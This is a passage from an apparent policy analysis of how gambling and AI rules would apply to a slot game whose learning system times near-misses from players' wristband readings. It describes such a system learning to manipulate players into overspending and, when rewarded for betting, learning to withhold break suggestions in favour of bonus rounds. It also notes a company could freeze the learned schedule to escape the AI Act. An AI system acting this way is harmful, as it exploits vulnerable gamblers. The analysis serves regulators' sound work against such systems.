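Nevada's rule from the 1980s is the easiest to apply to this game. The learning system does what Universal's table did, so a regulator could prove a breach from the software without measuring players' sweat. Britain's standard on random outcomes also bans replacing an ordinary losing result with a near-miss. But both rules depend on how the game produces its near-misses, so neither would clearly apply if the system left the results alone and learned when to play a sudden noise or slow down the last reel.

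The emotion recognition rules might not apply even to the version with the wristband, because the system only has to learn that a near-miss after several ordinary losses raises the wristband's reading, without inferring that anyone is excited or frustrated. The company could also copy the learned schedule into a fixed list and argue that the finished game contains no AI system and so falls outside the AI Act. The Digital Fairness Act's ban on manipulative interfaces would not depend on whether a game uses AI.

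Proving manipulation under the AI Act would probably take an experiment. Suppose 30 per cent of players exceed the spending limit they set for themselves when near-misses come at random, and 33 per cent do so when the learning system times them. With 1,000 players in each group, that difference is about 1.4 standard errors and could easily be chance, whereas with 10,000 in each it is about 4.6. A regulator would need the company's cooperation, or the power to demand it, to run a trial that large.

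Even a convincing result would not show which players the learned schedule had caused to overspend, because about 30 of every 33 who overspent under it would have done so anyway. The Act's wording helps with this problem because it covers distorting the behaviour of a group as well as of one person. The regulator would still have to show that the harm was significant, and existing research provides better evidence that near-misses lead to faster spins and larger bets than that they lead to longer sessions.

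### Whether the same sensors can protect players

A gambling company could object that strict limits on sensors would also remove a way to protect players. The slot-machine patents that mention blocking bets or stopping play give this argument some support. A wristband might reveal distress before the player does anything about it. Britain's rules forbid encouraging customers to continue after they indicate that they want to stop, but many people in trouble never indicate this.

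Whether a sensor protects anyone depends on how its readings are used and what the system is rewarded for. Suppose the game can respond to signs of distress by suggesting a break, and 30 per cent of players who see the suggestion stop for the day. A system rewarded for the amount people bet would soon learn not to suggest breaks, and might learn to offer a bonus round instead. A system that used the same wristband readings but was rewarded when players kept to their own spending limits could learn to suggest the break.

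A rule could let companies use bodily readings to protect players by slowing or stopping play, but not to choose what players see or to train the system that makes that choice. Inspectors could test compliance with recordings of calm and agitated players, as an auditor would test for targeting. If an agitated player got anything other than a slower game, a break or an offer of help, the company would have to explain why. The rule would not cover a game tuned in advance with a response model, so regulators would still need bans on particular features or on manipulation.
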